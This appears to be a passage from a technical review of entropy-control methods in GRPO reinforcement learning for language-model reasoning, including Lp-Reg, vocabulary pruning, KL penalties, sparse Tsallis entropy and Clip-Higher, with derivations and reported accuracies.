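Huang, Xu and colleagues designed Low-probability Regularization (Lp-Reg) for this problem. In a GRPO run, they found that among candidate tokens with probabilities below 10%, words such as "wait" and "perhaps" had a higher average probability throughout training than irrelevant words such as "cost" and "fine". A probability threshold should therefore remove many irrelevant tokens and keep many useful ones, although the two groups overlap.

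Lp-Reg uses a min-p rule that discards tokens with less than 2% of the top token's probability. It rescales the remaining probabilities to form a proxy distribution, and then penalises the policy for departing from the proxy:

$$\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{proxy}} \,\|\, \pi)$$

The penalty applies only when the sampled token has a negative advantage, passes the filter, and is among the least likely 1% of sampled tokens in the batch (0.5% for the 32B model). An ordinary update would make these rare but plausible tokens even less likely.

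When the proxy comes from the current policy, the formula simplifies. Every token that passes the filter has a proxy probability of $p_v/(1-\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the total probability of the discarded tokens. The penalty is then

$$\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{proxy}} \,\|\, \pi) = -\ln(1-\varepsilon)$$

This penalty acts directly on tail mass. With the proxy held fixed, its gradient lowers the logit of every discarded token and raises the others, each in proportion to its probability. Unlike SIREN, AEnt and TRE, Lp-Reg therefore actively lowers the tail's probability at the positions where it applies.

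By the same formula, Lp-Reg's penalty gives a single rare word little protection. Suppose "wait" has a probability of 2%, the discarded tokens have 5% in total, and the advantage is −0.58. The reward lowers the logit of "wait" by 0.57 times the learning rate, while the penalty, with $\beta = 1$, raises it by only 0.001 times the learning rate. Much of Lp-Reg's benefit may come from suppressing the tail rather than protecting particular words. But Huang, Xu and colleagues found that exploratory words stayed more frequent with Lp-Reg than with plain GRPO.

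With one update per batch of rollouts, Lp-Reg reached an average accuracy of 60.2% on Qwen3-14B and 52.5% on Qwen2.5-32B, compared with 57.4% and 48.6% for plain GRPO. The 32B run stayed stable for 3,000 steps. With eight updates per batch, Lp-Reg still beat plain GRPO by 6.0 points on the 14B model and 3.3 points on the 32B model, but at least one other method did slightly better at each size. All figures use the best score from each run.

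In an ablation on the 14B model, Huang, Xu and colleagues removed the filter and excluded all tokens below the noise threshold from the gradient update. Accuracy collapsed and entropy exploded. This fits the earlier calculation that nearly all of the reward's correction comes from draws that land in the tail, so excluding those draws leaves little to keep the tail's probability down.

A fixed threshold did worse than the min-p rule but better than plain GRPO. Applying the same penalty to the 1% of tokens with the highest entropy, instead of those with the lowest probability, didn't help. Entropy spiked briefly and then collapsed.

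The filter still discards some useful tokens. When the top token has 95% probability, it removes every token below 1.9%, including a "Suppose" at 0.1% that begins the only workable argument. The cutoff falls to 0.4% when the top token has 20%, so Lp-Reg protects rare tokens mostly where the model is already unsure.

### Removing tail tokens from the rollouts

Some methods stop the model from sampling tail tokens during training. One of them, dynamic vocabulary pruning, was designed for numerical errors on rare tokens, not for entropy bonuses. Li, Xu and colleagues remove every token with less than $e^{-13}$ of the top token's probability, in both the inference engine and the training code. They rescale the others and apply the reward only to the resulting distribution. For a token $a$ that survives, the update follows

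$$\nabla \ln \pi_S(a) = \nabla z_a - \sum_{k \in S} \pi_S(k)\,\nabla z_k$$

where $\pi_S$ is the rescaled policy. The logits of removed tokens don't appear in this formula, so the reward neither raises nor lowers them directly. Tail mass outside the set is harmless while the mask is in place, but it is also uncorrected, and it could reappear if someone later samples from the full vocabulary.

Li, Xu and colleagues prove that pruning changes the expected reward by at most the product of the maximum reward, the response length and the largest probability removed at any position. With a maximum reward of 1 and responses of 16,384 tokens, the bound is 0.16 if pruning never removes more than 0.001% of the probability. At 0.01%, the bound exceeds 1 and is uninformative. They argue that the removed probability is practically zero in nearly all contexts.

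That is plausible for an ordinary model, but an entropy bonus could change it. The threshold would exclude a 4.3% leak spread over 150,000 tokens but keep a 6.5% leak spread over 1,000. Pruning therefore removes the tail only when its probability is spread very thinly. Combined with another correction for mismatched probabilities, pruning raised the score on AIME 2025 by 26.6% relative to the best result of the uncorrected method.

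*Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) describes NLPO, an earlier method whose mask changes more slowly. NLPO keeps a copy of the policy, updates it only once every fixed number of steps, and limits the policy to tokens in the copy's nucleus. A tail token whose probability has just grown can't enter that nucleus until the copy is next updated. This delay should slow the feedback in which probability leaking to tail tokens enlarges the nucleus, and the larger nucleus allows more leakage.

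An entropy bonus computed over the full vocabulary works badly with any sampling mask. The bonus keeps raising the probability of tail tokens, while the mask prevents those tokens from being sampled, so the reward cannot correct the increase. Computing entropy from the masked probabilities avoids this by restricting the bonus to the tokens the mask allows.

### A penalty for leaving the reference model

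GRPO's original formula includes a KL penalty that keeps the policy close to a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. It opposes the bonus at every position, including on problems where the reward gives no signal. With a bonus coefficient $\beta$ and a penalty coefficient $\beta_{\text{KL}}$, the best policy at one position is

$$p_v \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(v)^{\beta_{\text{KL}}/(\beta_{\text{KL}}+\beta)}\; e^{Q_v/(\beta_{\text{KL}}+\beta)}$$

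If every token has the same expected reward $Q_v$, this is the reference model at a temperature of $1 + \beta/\beta_{\text{KL}}$. Suppose the reference model has one sensible token and a uniform tail with 0.05% of the probability. If the penalty coefficient is ten times the bonus coefficient, the tail grows to 0.3%. If it is twice as large, the tail grows to 25%, and if the two are equal, to 90%. A KL penalty can thus keep the tail small, but only if it is much stronger than the bonus.

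Neither Jiang and colleagues nor Huang, Lu and colleagues used a KL penalty in training, so only the reward opposed the bonus in their runs. The explosion at a coefficient of 0.005 might not have happened with a KL penalty. But the penalty also resists useful changes, because it can't distinguish a stray syllable from a good new step to which the reference model assigned low probability.

KL-Cov, from Cui and colleagues, uses no bonus and applies a KL penalty more selectively, only to the tokens where high probability and high advantage coincide most strongly, because updates there reduce entropy the most. It slows entropy collapse without rewarding the tail, but it doesn't remove probability that has already leaked there. In the TRE experiments with the 1.5B model, KL-Cov scored 58.2% on MATH and 66.5% on Countdown, almost as much as TRE-P. With the 7B model, it fell further behind on Countdown,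 scoring 73.4% compared with TRE-P's 75.3%.

### Sparse Tsallis entropy

A different entropy formula can reduce the reward for spreading probability thinly, without choosing a set of tokens. Lee and colleagues took theirs from a family that the physicist Constantino Tsallis introduced:

$$S_q(p) = \frac{k}{q-1}\left(1 - \sum_v p_v^q\right)$$

With $k = 1$, Tsallis entropy becomes ordinary entropy as $q$ approaches 1. For any $q$ above 1, it can't exceed $k/(q-1)$, however large the vocabulary. Sparse Tsallis entropy uses $q = 2$ and $k = 1/2$, and its performance loss has a constant bound.

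*Perspectives on Tsallis Statistics for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes $q$ as a parameter that controls whether a policy is dense or sparse, and lists among the reported benefits that bad actions are removed automatically in large action spaces. *Hard Prompts Made Interpretable* (2024) uses sparse Tsallis entropy to guide a system that learns to write prompts, so its actions are vocabulary tokens. The best policy gives non-zero probability only to the tokens with the highest expected value, and a smaller entropy coefficient reduces the number of these tokens.

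This approach uses expected reward to decide which tokens remain, so the set doesn't grow as probability leaks into the tail. But it requires good estimates of each token's value, which GRPO doesn't have for tokens it rarely samples. The approach is promising in theory, but it needs to be tested against an ordinary bonus of similar strength on long reasoning problems.

### Looser clipping instead of a bonus

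Researchers can also drop the bonus and raise GRPO's upper clipping limit, a method called Clip-Higher. A tail token then gains probability only if the model samples it and the response still succeeds, so the method doesn't steadily raise the probability of the whole tail. Probability already on tail tokens stays there unless the reward corrects it.

Clip-Higher has mostly given good results. Huang, Xu and colleagues found that, with eight updates per batch, it raised average accuracy from 51.1% to 56.2% on Qwen3-14B and from 47.3% to 51.5% on Qwen2.5-32B. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues saw a gain of 5.3 points on their 8B model but only 1.4 on their 4B model. Jiang and colleagues trained with the looser limit, so SIREN's gains come on top of it.

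Clip-Higher can still let entropy climb. Huang, Xu and colleagues saw it rise continuously on the 14B model. They consider the rise partly artificial, and stray tokens in successful responses could contribute to it. Clip-Higher also has no effect when training makes only one update per batch, because the new and old probabilities are then equal and nothing is clipped. Plain GRPO with one update per batch scored slightly higher than Clip-Higher with eight updates on the 14B model, and about 3 points lower on the 32B model.
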